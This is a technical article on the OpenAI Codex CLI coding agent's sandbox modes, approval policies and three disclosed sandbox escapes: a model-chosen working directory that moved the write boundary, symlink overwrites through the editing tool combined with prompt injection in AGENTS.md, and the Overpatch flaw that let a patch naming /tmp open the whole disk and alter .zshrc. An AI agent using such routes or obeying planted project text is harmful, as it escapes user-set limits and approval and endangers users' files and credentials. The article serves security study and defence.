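# OpenAI Codex CLI: disclosed flaws in its sandbox and approval policy, and how they were fixed

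## How Codex CLI limits and approves commands

Codex CLI is OpenAI's open-source coding agent for the terminal. A developer starts it in a project folder and describes a task, such as repairing a failing test. A language model then reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's own computer. OpenAI released the tool on 16 April 2025 under the Apache 2 licence. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, saw it as OpenAI's version of Claude Code, a terminal agent that Anthropic had not released as open source. The same agent now also works in code editors, in a desktop app and on OpenAI's servers. As of late November 2026, the terminal version used the model GPT-6.2 Sol by default, according to a guide by Crosley.

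The model runs in the cloud and cannot directly access the developer's machine. A local program, the harness, passes messages between the developer and the model and carries out the model's requests. According to Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), the harness's logic, including sandboxing, is in a large Rust program started by a thin launcher.

That harness can do everything that the person who started it can do, which the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen calls "powerful and potentially dangerous" (Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*). On a typical developer's laptop, that includes access to private keys, saved passwords and the source code of other projects, and the ability to publish new code under the developer's name.

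A model can misuse those rights by mistake, for example by deleting the wrong folder, or because someone else told it to. A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as library documentation, bug reports from strangers, and web pages. This text reaches the model in the same stream as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only meant to read. An attacker can therefore plant a sentence in this text and get the model to follow it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The attacker can do this without access to the victim's computer, as long as the agent reads the planted text.

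Training can make a model less likely to obey such text, but OpenAI does not rely on training alone. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 18 November 2026) describes file and network limits that users control on macOS, Linux and Windows. Bolin calls these limits a further layer of defence on top of training and alignment, and says that running commands is risky and one of the things Codex does most often.

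Codex controls commands with a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, and an approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before it acts.

### The three sandbox modes

The operating system enforces the sandbox, so the limits hold whatever the model has come to believe. A setting called the sandbox mode fixes how tight they are. OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines its three values, here as they stood in June 2026:

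- `read-only` lets Codex inspect files. It needs approval to edit them or to run commands.
- `workspace-write` lets Codex edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace, with network access off unless the user turns it on.
- `danger-full-access` removes the file limits and the network limits together.

The workspace is the folder in which the user started Codex, plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`. Users can add more writable roots, which are folders where the sandbox permits writing. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, Codex keeps the `.git` folder in each writable root read-only, along with the `.codex` and `.agents` folders where they exist, and everything inside all three. If `.git` is a file that points to a Git directory elsewhere, Codex keeps that directory read-only too.

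These exceptions exist because Git can run scripts that it finds in `.git`, and `.codex` can hold project configuration that Codex loads at a later start. A sandboxed command with write access to either directory could arrange for something to run outside the sandbox later.

Codex restricts reading much less than writing. In the default mode, Wiesen writes, it can read files almost anywhere on the machine, so a command that may write only in the project folder can still open a private key in the user's home directory. It is mostly the network limit that prevents the command from sending the key elsewhere. Users can also block commands from reading specific files or file patterns, which protects local secrets while still allowing commands to write in the workspace.

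The one-line setting that turns on the network gives commands unrestricted outbound access unless the user also turns on the network proxy, a separate feature that is off by default. The proxy limits commands to a list of allowed destinations, which is empty until the user adds to it. Deny rules override allow rules, and addresses on the local machine or private network stay blocked unless the user makes an exception. OpenAI acknowledges that an attacker who controls the name server for a permitted host may be able to change the address its name resolves to after Codex has checked it. The check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and OpenAI advises anyone who faces hostile name servers to block traffic at a lower layer as well.

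### The approval policies

The approval policy also has three main values and some older ones. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks for approval before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it works within the sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside it. Under `never`, it does not ask.

The `never` approval policy does not loosen the sandbox. Codex does what it can within the sandbox's limits and does not ask to exceed them. The risky combination is `never` with `danger-full-access`, which lets Codex run commands without a sandbox or approval prompts. The command-line option for this combination is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short.

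The common pairings work out as follows.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What Codex does without asking | What happens beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Reads files and answers questions | Codex asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
| `read-only` | `never` | Reads files | Codex never asks, and the limits stay in place |
| `workspace-write` | `untrusted` | Reads and edits files in the workspace, runs commands that it counts as safe | Codex asks before it runs other commands |
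| `workspace-write` | `on-request` (the "Auto" preset) | Reads files, edits and runs commands in the workspace | Codex asks before it edits elsewhere or uses the network |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | The same work within the workspace | Codex never asks, and the limits stay in place |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | Anything the user's account can do | No limit remains, and Codex never asks |

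Codex recommends the Auto preset for folders under version control, where the user can usually undo a bad edit, and `read-only` for other folders. It may also start in `read-only` until the user says they trust the folder. OpenAI has changed these defaults several times since 2025.

A finer-grained policy also lets a user keep some kinds of approval prompts, such as those for leaving the sandbox, and have Codex reject other kinds automatically.

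OpenAI says Codex has a sandbox to prevent approval fatigue, in which people who must confirm every harmless command soon confirm without reading. In September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox, so users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read a file, or give Codex full access and approve nothing. The sandbox lets most commands run without approval but limits what they can do. Those limits have to be right because nobody reviews the commands that run within them.

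### The path of a command

Suppose a developer using the Auto preset asks Codex to upgrade a library and rerun the tests.

The model outputs a structured request that names a command. Nothing has happened on the machine at this point, and the harness must determine how to handle the request.

Codex first classifies the command. It has a built-in list of commands it treats as harmless, and users can add their own rules. Each rule applies to commands that begin with certain words, and Codex then allows them outside the sandbox, prompts the user or forbids them. The built-in list matters most under the `untrusted` approval policy, where Codex runs only known-safe read operations without asking. Any command that can change the state of the machine or start another program needs approval.

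This sorting is hard for programs like Git, which can print a project's history or overwrite a file depending on the options that follow its name. OpenAI therefore requires approval for destructive Git operations and for options that redirect Git's output or override its configuration. Checking the program's name against a list is not enough. Codex's harness has to interpret the whole command line as Git will, and it has sometimes failed to do so.

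Codex then decides whether to ask for approval, based on the classification, the sandbox mode and the approval policy. The test command might well trigger a prompt under `untrusted`, but it does not under the Auto preset because running tests is ordinary work within the workspace.

Codex then starts the command in the sandbox. The operating system runs it with reduced rights, and every program the command starts has the same limits. This inheritance is essential because developers' tools usually start other programs. A test runner, for example, may start a compiler, which starts further programs, none of them mentioned in the model's request. Checking the command's text would reveal little about these programs, but the sandbox restricts them all.

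During the upgrade, the package manager tries to download from the internet, and the sandbox blocks it. Codex then follows the approval policy and asks the developer for permission to continue. If the developer agrees, the command runs with access that the sandbox would have denied; otherwise, the model has to find another way or give up. Under the `never` policy, Codex would not have asked.

With the Auto-review option, Codex sends eligible approval requests to a second model instead of a person. The model checks for attempts to send data out, search for credentials, weaken security persistently or take destructive actions. According to OpenAI, low- and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy permits, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. Like a human reviewer,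 the second model receives only actions for which Codex already requires approval, so it does not review a command that the harness wrongly treats as needing none.

OpenAI turns on Auto-review for its own internal use of Codex, allows `read-only` and `workspace-write` but not full access, and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

### How each operating system enforces the limits

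Codex has no single sandbox that works everywhere. It translates the chosen mode into whatever the operating system provides.

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox framework. Codex generates a profile of what the command may do and runs the command through Apple's `sandbox-exec` tool, which applies that profile. Changing the limits requires only a different profile. If the user restricts reading as well as writing, Codex can add a curated set of permissions for macOS's own files, so that common tools keep working without access to the whole system folder.

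On Linux, the Codex CLI sandbox combines Bubblewrap and seccomp. Bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, starts a program with its own private view of the file system, in which folders can be visible but read-only. Seccomp is a filter in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that blocks certain requests from a program to the kernel. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described an earlier design without Bubblewrap, which restricted file access with Landlock, another kernel feature, and blocked the network with seccomp. OpenAI moved to Bubblewrap in version 0.115, though one of the commands for testing the sandbox still has the alias `landlock`.

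The newer Linux design depends on the machine's configuration. Codex uses the first copy of Bubblewrap it finds on the system's search path. If it finds none, it uses a bundled helper, which works only if Linux lets ordinary users create namespaces, the private views just described. Some distributions restrict this, and Codex shows a warning at startup when it cannot create a namespace. Containers such as Docker's can block the same operations. In that case, OpenAI suggests running Codex with full access inside the container and relying on the container for isolation. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

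Sandboxing Codex took OpenAI the most work on Windows. The company considered and rejected three built-in Windows mechanisms. AppContainer suits applications whose needs are known in advance, unlike those of a coding agent. Windows Sandbox provides a temporary desktop, but Codex has to work on the user's real files. Windows Sandbox is also unavailable in the Home edition of Windows. Integrity labels would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program on the machine.

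So OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox. The first version ran commands under a restricted token, a record of identity and rights that causes Windows to run two permission checks on each attempted write. Both the user and a special identity that Codex creates for the sandbox must have permission to write to the file, and Codex gives that identity write access only to the writable roots. The prototype limited network access only by changing settings so that common tools would fail to connect. A program that ignored those settings could still open a connection, and Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and too weak for hostile code.

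The redesigned version keeps the restricted token but runs commands under separate local accounts, which Codex creates during a setup step that needs administrator rights. Windows Firewall blocks all outbound traffic from one account, `CodexSandboxOffline`, but not from the other, `CodexSandboxOnline`. The separate account makes the firewall usable, because a rule aimed at the real user would also have blocked that person's other programs. The older design remains as a fallback (Vaughan, 2026, *Inside the Codex Sandbox*). Two Windows users with the same sandbox mode may therefore have very different protection against a program that actively tries to reach the internet.

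### What runs outside the sandbox

The sandbox restricts the commands that Codex starts, but not Codex itself. On Windows, Wiesen writes, the main program runs as the real user and passes each command to a separate runner, which starts it under the restricted token. This division makes sense because something with full rights has to build the sandbox and talk to the model. But if Codex itself reads a file from an untrusted project and acts on it directly, the sandbox does not restrict those actions.

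Some commands also run outside the sandbox by design. A user can approve a request to do this, or write a rule that always allows it for certain commands. A broad rule is easy to forget, and it still applies after the task that prompted it is done.

Web search has a separate setting from the network limit on commands. By default, it returns results from an OpenAI-maintained index rather than from live pages. This makes Codex less likely to read instructions recently planted on a page, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. With full access, live search becomes the default.

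MCP servers are external programs that give the agent more tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Bolin uses one as the example of a program that a user can sandbox with the `codex sandbox` command, which suggests that MCP servers are not sandboxed automatically. Approval also works differently for their tools. Codex always asks before a tool call labeled "destructive", but the tool supplies that label, so the safeguard depends on the tool describing itself accurately.

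### Skipped prompts and crossed boundaries

Codex's two controls, the approval policy and the sandbox, can each fail. In an approval bypass, an action goes ahead without the approval prompt that the user's policy requires. In a sandbox escape, a command or file write reaches something that the sandbox mode should have blocked. Prompt injection, by contrast, is a way of getting the model to make a harmful request, which the two controls exist to contain.

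If a user has chosen `workspace-write` with `untrusted` and Codex mistakes a dangerous command for a harmless one, the command bypasses approval but does not escape the sandbox. It runs without a prompt and can damage the project folder, but not the folders next to it.

A user who has chosen `workspace-write` with `never` expects no approval prompts, so there is none to skip. If Codex misidentifies the writable folders and lets a command write to the user's home directory, that is a sandbox escape without an approval bypass.

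A single flaw can also bypass both the approval prompt and the sandbox. This happens if the harness starts a program from an untrusted project's settings with the user's full rights and without asking for approval.

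## The working directory that the model could choose

In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex CLI could let a command write outside the project. When the model requested a command, it could also choose the folder in which the command started, and Codex treated that folder as writable even if it lay outside the project. OpenAI disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-59532, on 19 September 2025 in a GitHub advisory, *Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic*.

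### Why a command needs a working directory

Every program starts in a folder called its working directory, or cwd. If the program opens a file by a relative path such as `src/cart.js`, the operating system looks for the file starting from that folder. Many developer tools also use the working directory to work out which project they are dealing with. Git looks there for a repository, and the package manager npm looks there for a file that describes the project. The same test command can therefore test different projects, depending on where it starts.

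A model working on a project with several parts has to be able to choose the folder in which each command runs. In Codex, the model's request to run a shell command contained the command, an optional `workdir` field for the folder and an optional time limit. If the model left `workdir` empty, Codex used the session's folder, normally the one where the user started Codex. Codex appended a relative `workdir` path to the session's folder path, and used an absolute path in place of the session's folder.

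The harm arose because Codex also used the model's chosen working directory to set the sandbox's boundary. Choosing the directory does little harm by itself, because starting a command in a folder does not give it permission to write there, and Codex already let commands read files almost anywhere.

### How one value came to do two jobs

In `workspace-write` mode, Codex has to turn "the workspace" into a path before it can tell the operating system what to allow. Early code used the folder in which Codex was running. The model could not change that folder, so it could not move the sandbox's boundary.

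OpenAI then wanted to offer Codex as an MCP server, so that other programs could call it. A user might want a session in a different folder from the server's. The change *feat: make cwd a required field of Config* therefore gave each session its own folder and passed paths between functions instead of looking up the current folder. According to comments in the new code, Codex resolves sandbox policies against the session's folder.

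For shell commands, however, the code worked out the command's folder from the model's `workdir`, stored it as `cwd`, and passed that to the function that lists the writable roots. This wrongly assumed that a command's starting folder is the same as the user's workspace. The session's folder was also called `cwd`, and the two folders were identical whenever the model left `workdir` empty, so in those cases the mistake had no visible effect.

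The same change correctly checked each edit made with apply_patch, Codex's file-editing tool, against the session's folder, so naming another `workdir` did not expand where the tool could edit files.

AGCodex, a third-party project built from Codex's code, contains the later version of the mistake. On macOS, a function in docs.rs' *seatbelt.rs* takes a single `cwd`, computes the writable roots from it and starts the command in it. On Linux, the code in docs.rs' *landlock.rs* has a variable named `sandbox_policy_cwd` but sets it to the command's folder. The code that calls both, in docs.rs' *exec.rs*, passes them the command's folder.

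Each function looks reasonable on its own, because nothing about the path it receives shows that the path came from a model. Tests of these functions could not easily have caught the problem either, because a function that accepts only one folder cannot be tested with two different ones.

### How text in a repository could move the boundary

The model writes `workdir` in the same output as the command, so a prompt injection that influences one can influence the other. An attacker might plant the injection in a new package's README, as in an example the security company Pillar Security gives for a later Codex flaw. In the affected versions, the injection could have led the model to name a folder outside the project. The request might not have looked odd, since ordinary build instructions often specify where to run a command.

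The flaw could cause damage even without an attacker. A model comparing two neighbouring projects might choose their shared parent folder as the working directory because it contains both. If the model then ran a clean-up command that deleted too much, the sandbox would not have protected the rest of that folder.

### An example with paths

Suppose Ana starts Codex 0.38.0 in `workspace-write` mode from `/home/ana/shop`, and the model sets a command's working directory to `/home/ana`. Codex makes `/home/ana` a writable root instead of `/home/ana/shop`. A writable root normally includes everything beneath it, so the command can change almost anything in Ana's home directory.

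| Place | Codex CLI 0.38.0 | Codex CLI 0.39.0 |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop` | Writable | Writable |
| The project's `.git` folder, on macOS | Writable | Read-only |
| Another project, such as `/home/ana/payroll` | Writable | Not writable |
| Settings and keys in Ana's home directory | Writable | Not writable |
| `/tmp` and the folder named by `$TMPDIR` | Writable | Writable |
| Extra writable roots that Ana has configured | Writable | Writable |
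| System files that Ana's account cannot change | Not writable | Not writable |

The temporary folders appear in both columns because they are part of the workspace by default. The sample configuration in the change *feat: add /tmp by default* also described the session's working directory as writable, which is what the code should have ensured.

The flaw also weakened protection inside the project, as the `.git` row shows. On macOS, the change *feat: make .git read-only within a writable root when using Seatbelt* had protected the `.git` folder at the top level of a writable root. With `/home/ana` as the root, the project's `.git` was one level further down and lost that protection. Codex's developers knew about this limitation, because one of their tests checks that `.git` is writable when the repository's parent folder is the writable root.

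The reuse could also make the sandbox too restrictive. If the model started a command in `/home/ana/shop/api`, only that subfolder counted as the workspace, so the command could fail when it tried to write elsewhere in `shop`.

Under the Auto preset, Ana would probably not have seen an approval prompt for the wider access. Codex usually prompts when a command needs to go outside the sandbox boundary, and this command stayed within the boundary that Codex had just set for it.

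The flaw affected only `workspace-write` mode. In `read-only` mode, the list of writable roots is empty regardless of the working directory, and `danger-full-access` has no sandbox to bypass. The Windows version had no sandbox yet, so the flaw mattered only on macOS and Linux.

### What the advisory covers

According to the GitHub advisory, the flaw allowed arbitrary file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permission. Ordinary file permissions still protected the system files in the table.

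The advisory does not specify how the flaw allows "command execution" beyond the commands Codex was designed to run, but file writes are enough. As with a writable `.git` folder, the danger is that other programs run some of the files automatically, outside the sandbox. In a home directory, these files usually include the script that a shell runs when the user opens a terminal.

The flaw did not affect the network block, because a separate on-or-off setting controls that block and does not depend on any folder. If the user had left the network off, the command itself stayed offline. Code that ran later through an altered startup script would not have had that restriction, so the block limited the damage less than it might seem.

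OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, which counts as high. According to the breakdown on GitHub, an attacker can act over the network, the attack is not complex, and the victim only has to use the software normally. The possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is rated high. Although the flaw concerns writing, the high confidentiality rating makes sense if an attacker can go on to run code outside the sandbox.

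No attacks were known when the details were published. Arawa's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) includes an assessment dated 23 September 2025, which lists exploitation as "none", rates the attack as not automatable, and lists the potential technical impact as "total".

Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the flaw. The advisory gives no date for the report, so it is unclear how long OpenAI took to respond, but the remaining steps took less than a week:

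- On 17 September 2025, the CVE number was reserved, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025).
- On 18 September, Michael Bolin of OpenAI committed the fix.
- On 19 September, OpenAI published the advisory, with the repaired version already available.
- On 22 September, the US National Vulnerability Database published its entry.

### The fix in version 0.39.0

The fix separated the command's working directory from the directory used for the sandbox policy. In the commit message in *codex-linux-sandbox* (2025), Bolin points to the macOS and Linux functions that each took a single `cwd` and writes that `cwd` and `sandbox_cwd` should be set independently. The commit also added a test named `sandbox_distinguishes_command_and_policy_cwds`.

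The model can still choose where a command starts, but the sandbox's boundary now depends on where the user started the session. In Ana's case, the command still starts in `/home/ana` and can read the files there. If it tries to change a file outside `shop`, the operating system blocks the change, and Codex goes back to the approval policy to decide what to do next.

According to the advisory, the patch "canonicalizes and validates" the boundary. Canonicalising a path means resolving it to its real location on disk, following any symlinks (file-system entries that point elsewhere) and removing steps such as "up one folder". The same folder can have several names, and without this step a rule written for one might not match another. On macOS, for example, `/var` is another name for `/private/var`.

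Taking the path from the user's session fixed the flaw. Resolving the path would not have been enough. The macOS code in AGCodex already resolved every writable root to its real path and still had the flaw, because a real path such as `/home/ana` can still be the wrong boundary.

OpenAI could instead have kept the single value and rejected any `workdir` outside the project. The advisory's category, improper input validation, suggests this kind of fix. It would have stopped the escape, but it would also have prevented the model from starting a command elsewhere just to read something, and commands in a subfolder would still have had too small a writable area. Separating the values solves both problems.

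The Codex extension for code editors is numbered and updated separately from the terminal version, so its users had to install version 0.4.12 to get the fix. The release notes for the terminal version, *openai/codex rust-v0.39.0*, presented a new `/review` command as the main feature and listed the fix among the merged changes as "ensure cwd for conversation and sandbox are separate concerns". That title gives little hint that the change closed a serious security hole, so users needed the advisory to decide whether to update.

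Later changes in *linux-sandbox* show that the two folders remained easy to confuse. Change 13957 fixed a case where Codex derived part of a policy from the folder in the request but then enforced the policy using the sandbox's own folder. In April 2026, change 19841 replaced an ambiguous permission label, `:cwd`, with one for project roots. According to its description, the code still used the active working directory as the only project root, and project roots should be modelled separately from the folder in which a tool runs. OpenAI made both as routine code changes, and neither description reports a new escape.

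Another problem arose when users started Codex from a symlinked folder. The sandbox used the real path, as intended, but the command could start under the symlink's path, which did not exist inside the sandbox. According to change 14849 in *linux-sandbox*, commands could then fail. These failures were inconvenient, but safer than letting commands write in the wrong place.

### Who may supply the boundary

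In general, a limit must not be computed from values supplied by the party it restricts. Codex computed the sandbox's boundary from `workdir`, which the model supplied. Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux correctly enforced the boundary Codex gave them, but this protects the user only if the model cannot choose that boundary.

One way to apply the rule is to trace each part of the boundary to its source. In version 0.38.0, the extra writable roots came from configuration, `/tmp` was fixed in the code, and `$TMPDIR` came from the environment in which Codex was started. The remaining part, the working directory, could come from the model, which was enough to defeat the boundary.

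Under this rule, the model can still request a wider limit, and when Codex passes the request to the user, the user decides whether to grant it. With `workdir`, the wider limit took effect without anyone approving it.

The boundary also doesn't have to stay fixed for a whole session. *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (2026) explains that since that version, released on 20 August 2026, users have been able to change the working directory during a session with the command `/cd`. Under the rule, the boundary can follow a folder the user typed but not one the model typed. Developers have to preserve that distinction each time they pass a path to another part of the program, and OpenAI later made the same kind of error in the file-editing tool, in a flaw called Overpatch.

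## Symlinks and the file-editing tool

Codex CLI can change a file by running a command, such as a code formatter, or by using apply_patch, its own editing tool. Before version 0.12.0, only the commands ran in the sandbox. Codex made apply_patch edits itself, with the user's full rights, after checking that the patch named only files in writable folders. A symlink in the project could defeat that check and send the edit to a file elsewhere on the machine. OpenAI fixed this in July 2025 by running edits in the sandbox too. A year later, a researcher found a flaw, called Overpatch, that let a patch widen its own sandbox.

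### Why edits took a separate route

To edit files, the model writes a patch, a block of text that names one or more files and gives the lines to add or remove in each. It then calls apply_patch as if it were an ordinary program, though for a long time no such program existed. The change *feat: use the arg0 trick with apply_patch* describes the tool as a "virtual CLI", meaning that Codex intercepted any request that named the tool and made the edit in its own code.

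Intercepting the call let Codex read the patch and decide whether to ask the user before anything changed. But the harness then wrote the file itself, so the sandbox applied to commands but not to edits. Anthropic's Claude Code still has a similar division. According to *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* in the Claude Code Docs, its sandbox covers only shell commands, not its file tools.

Instead of sandboxing patches, Codex used a function named `is_write_patch_constrained_to_writable_paths()` to compare each path in the patch with the list of writable folders. If every path was in one of them, Codex applied the patch without asking. Because this check served as both the approval policy and the sandbox, a mistake in it would let a patch write outside those folders without a prompt.

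The function used the right boundary, but it falsely assumed that a path's name shows where a write to that path will end up.

### Why checking names is not enough

Suppose Ana's project in `/home/ana/shop` contains `notes.txt`, a symlink to a file in her home directory. The path `/home/ana/shop/notes.txt` begins with the project folder's path, so it passes the check. When Codex writes to it, the operating system follows the link and changes the file in Ana's home directory. Git stores symlinks along with a project's other files, so Ana can receive such a link by cloning a stranger's repository.

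Codex could instead have followed the link first and then checked the real location. Bolin considered this repair in *fix: run apply_patch calls through the sandbox* and rejected it for two reasons.

One reason is that file systems have hard links as well as symlinks, which are also called soft links. A file system stores a file's contents separately from its name, and the same contents can have several names in different folders. Each name is a hard link. Because none of them points to another, Codex would have nothing to follow. A program can check how many names a file has, but finding the others may mean searching the disk, which Bolin calls potentially expensive.

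A file can also have several names for legitimate reasons. The package manager pnpm, for example, can keep one copy of a library in a shared store and hard-link its files into every project that uses it. A rule that refused to edit any file with more than one name would block harmless work.

The other reason is that the write happens slightly after the check. If another program replaces `notes.txt` with a symlink in between, Codex writes to a place that it never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. A faster check would shorten the gap but not remove it. An attacker might not need an outside program, because a sandboxed command may create and replace files in the project, so a background process left by an earlier command could make the switch.

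### Running the edit as a sandboxed command

Bolin's fix was committed on 30 July 2025 as pull request 1705. Codex now applied a patch by running a second copy of itself in the user's chosen sandbox, like any other command, so it no longer had to predict where a write would go.

The change *fix: support special --codex-run-as-apply-patch arg*, committed two days earlier, added the option that makes this possible. On Linux, Codex already had a neater method, in which the program behaves differently depending on the name it is started under. Apple's `sandbox-exec` tool cannot set that name for the program it runs, so the edit needed an explicit option.

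With this design, the operating system checks the file's location as part of the write. When the sandboxed copy tries to open `notes.txt`, the system follows the link and blocks the write because the real file is outside the writable roots. An attacker can't bypass this check by replacing the file with a link at the last moment, because the location isn't checked separately beforehand.

The fix depends on the sandbox blocking writes through symlinks, so Bolin tested that on macOS and Linux. His script created two folders in the home directory, then ran a sandboxed command from the first that tried to overwrite a file in the second through a symlink, and displayed the file before and after the attempt. If the folders had been inside a temporary folder, the sandbox might have allowed the write for an unrelated reason, and the test would have shown little.

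The script tested the sandbox without a patch or the editing tool. Bolin wrote that the change deserved a proper integration test, which would exercise the parts together, but left it for later. According to the commentary *GhostApproval and the Symlink Trust Boundary* (2026), he merged such tests on 9 May 2026. In one, apply_patch tries to update a symlink whose target is outside the workspace. The test passes if the edit fails and the outside file is unchanged.

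Hard links are a partial exception. Bolin's script includes a note on how to repeat the test with a hard link, but his description gives no separate result. According to the commentary, the sandbox tested in 2026 blocks the creation of new hard links that cross the boundary. But if the user has already made one, writing through it works and also changes what the file contains under its name outside the project.

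This exception is hard to avoid, since the hard-linked file is both inside and outside the project. An attacker who can only offer a repository gains little from it, because Git does not store hard links. Accidental harm is more likely, such as when an edit in one project changes a library file shared with several others.

The repair did not help Windows users at first, because Codex for Windows did not yet have a sandbox.

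### CVE-2025-55345

The public learned of the flaw two weeks after Bolin's change. JFrog's *Codex CLI Symlink Arbitrary File Overwrite* (2025), published on 13 August, credits the discovery to Assaf Levkovich, a researcher at the software security company. JFrog scored the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

JFrog describes an attack that combines a symlink with a prompt injection. The attacker puts the injection in `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions for coding agents. The injection leads the model to edit a file that is really a link, which changes the link's target outside the project. JFrog warns that overwriting a file could lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine. As with the working-directory flaw, this can happen if another program later runs the overwritten file.

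According to Bolin's account of the old code, Codex applied the edit in JFrog's demonstration without any sandbox, so a link could have led to any file the user's account could change. The demonstration alone might understate the flaw's severity, because it wrote to a file in `/tmp`, which Codex now treats as part of the workspace.

MITRE's CVE record, *Unsafe symlink following in restricted workspace-write sandbox leads to RCE* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from the day of publication. CISA listed exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a public demonstration existed but CISA knew of no active attacks. It rated the attack as not automatable and its potential technical impact as total.

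Version 0.12.0 fixed the flaw. JFrog lists every earlier version as affected, and OSV's *Unsafe symlink following in restricted workspace-write sandbox leads to RCE* (2025) lists 0.12.0 as the first fixed version. Pull request 1705 is the fix. OSV lists it as such, and MITRE tags it "patch". It also matches JFrog's report, since Bolin describes the same weakness and removes the code that caused it.

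Bolin mentions neither JFrog nor an outside report in describing the change, so OpenAI may have been responding to Levkovich or may have noticed the problem independently. The remedy was to update, since JFrog offers no workaround.

Updating to 0.12.0 put edits under the sandbox, but until version 0.39.0 the model could still move the sandbox's boundary through `workdir` (CVE-2025-59532).

### From a fixed sandbox to permissions for each patch

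OpenAI later replaced Bolin's mechanism. *Route apply_patch through the environment filesystem* moved the edit from the second copy of Codex to a general layer for file operations. *fix: fix fs sandbox helper for apply_patch* describes a sandboxed helper that carries out those operations. Codex sends the helper a policy stating which files it may read and write. The edit still runs under the operating system's limits, but those limits now depend on Codex preparing the right policy.

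Codex had also become able to widen a command's file permissions, which had already caused trouble. According to Bolin's description of change 13451, preserved in *Agent IDE*, a project built from Codex's code, widening could erase rules that explicitly denied access to certain folders. Codex might then treat a policy as allowing writes everywhere and skip the operating system's sandbox when it was still needed. The change kept those rules in place.

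None of these descriptions mentions the rule behind Overpatch, and it is unclear when the rule was added. They do show how an edit could run in a sandbox and still have the wrong permissions.

### Overpatch and the parent folder

Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI reported Overpatch to OpenAI on 12 August 2026, together with Heapjack, a flaw in one of Codex's helper programs. Smith (2026) reports in *Codex Sandbox Escapes Show Why Agent Guardrails Can't Live Inside the Agent* that OpenAI fixed both within eight days and that Accomplish published the details on 15 September. Version 0.149.0, released on 20 August, fixes Overpatch. OpenAI does not appear to have published an advisory or a CVE number for it, so the public account comes from Accomplish, as Smith reports it.

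Before applying a patch, the tool worked out which folders the patch needed to write to. It granted access to the parent folder of each path named in the patch, because a patch may create a new file, and creating a file requires permission to write in the folder that will hold it.

For Ana's project, the rule gives these results:

| Path named in the patch | Its parent folder | What the patch may then change |
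|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop/src/cart.js` | `/home/ana/shop/src` | One folder in the project |
| `/home/ana/shop/README.md` | `/home/ana/shop` | The project |
| `/tmp/build.log` | `/tmp` | The temporary folder |
| `/tmp` | `/` | Anything on the disk that Ana's account can change |

The first three rows are harmless. If a file is beneath a writable root, its parent is either that root or another folder beneath it, so the rule grants nothing new. But in the last row, `/tmp` is itself a writable root, and its parent is `/`, the root of the disk, which contains every other folder.

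The false assumption was that a patch allowed to write to a path may also write to that path's parent. This fails only at the top of each writable root. It also helps explain why the user saw no approval prompt. A check of whether `/tmp` is in the workspace would correctly pass, and only the next step, from `/tmp` to its parent, leaves the workspace.

Yomtov's demonstration used a patch with two entries. One wrote through a symlink into the user's home directory to change `.zshrc`, a script that zsh runs when it starts. The sandbox would normally have blocked this write, as it did in the May 2026 test. But the other entry named `/tmp`, which extended the patch's write access to the whole disk, including the home directory. The next shell to start ran the altered script outside the sandbox, as would every later one until someone repaired the file.

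The `/tmp` edit did not need to succeed, and it failed, presumably because `/tmp` is a folder and not a text file. Smith reports that the wider permissions stayed in place anyway. Codex has to set the limits before the restricted work begins, so it probably collects the parent folders of all the entries first and gives the patch one combined set of permissions. If an entry later fails, the permission it added is already in that set, and the other entry can use it.

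Either of two changes to that order would have blocked this patch. Codex could have given each entry its own permissions, so that the entry for `.zshrc` could not use the access granted for `/tmp`. Or it could have checked that every entry was a possible edit before granting any access. Neither change would have corrected the parent-folder rule, which another patch might still have exploited.

### What the 2025 repair did not cover

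Bolin's fix accounted for where a write really goes, but it relied on the edit running under the sandbox the user had specified, as it did in the 2025 design. By the time of Overpatch, the text of the patch could change that sandbox. The operating system correctly followed the symlink to `.zshrc`, and the policy allowed the write.

The tests had the same limitation. Bolin's script and the 2026 test, as the commentary describes it, both put the outside file in a place that the sandbox forbids and check that a link cannot reach it. Both could pass on a version with the Overpatch flaw, because neither uses a patch that changes what the sandbox forbids. To catch the flaw, a test would have to inspect the permissions that Codex calculates from a patch, including a patch that names the top of a writable root.

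The same gap weakens a favourable assessment published 15 days before Yomtov reported Overpatch. On 8 July 2026, the security company Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a symlink problem in six other coding assistants. An approval prompt could show the harmless name of a link while the edit changed the file behind it. *GhostApproval and the Symlink Trust Boundary*, dated 28 July, argued that Codex was missing from Wiz's list because its sandbox blocks such writes whatever the prompt shows. The commentary had good evidence that the sandbox stopped links from crossing a correct boundary, but it assumed the boundary was correct.

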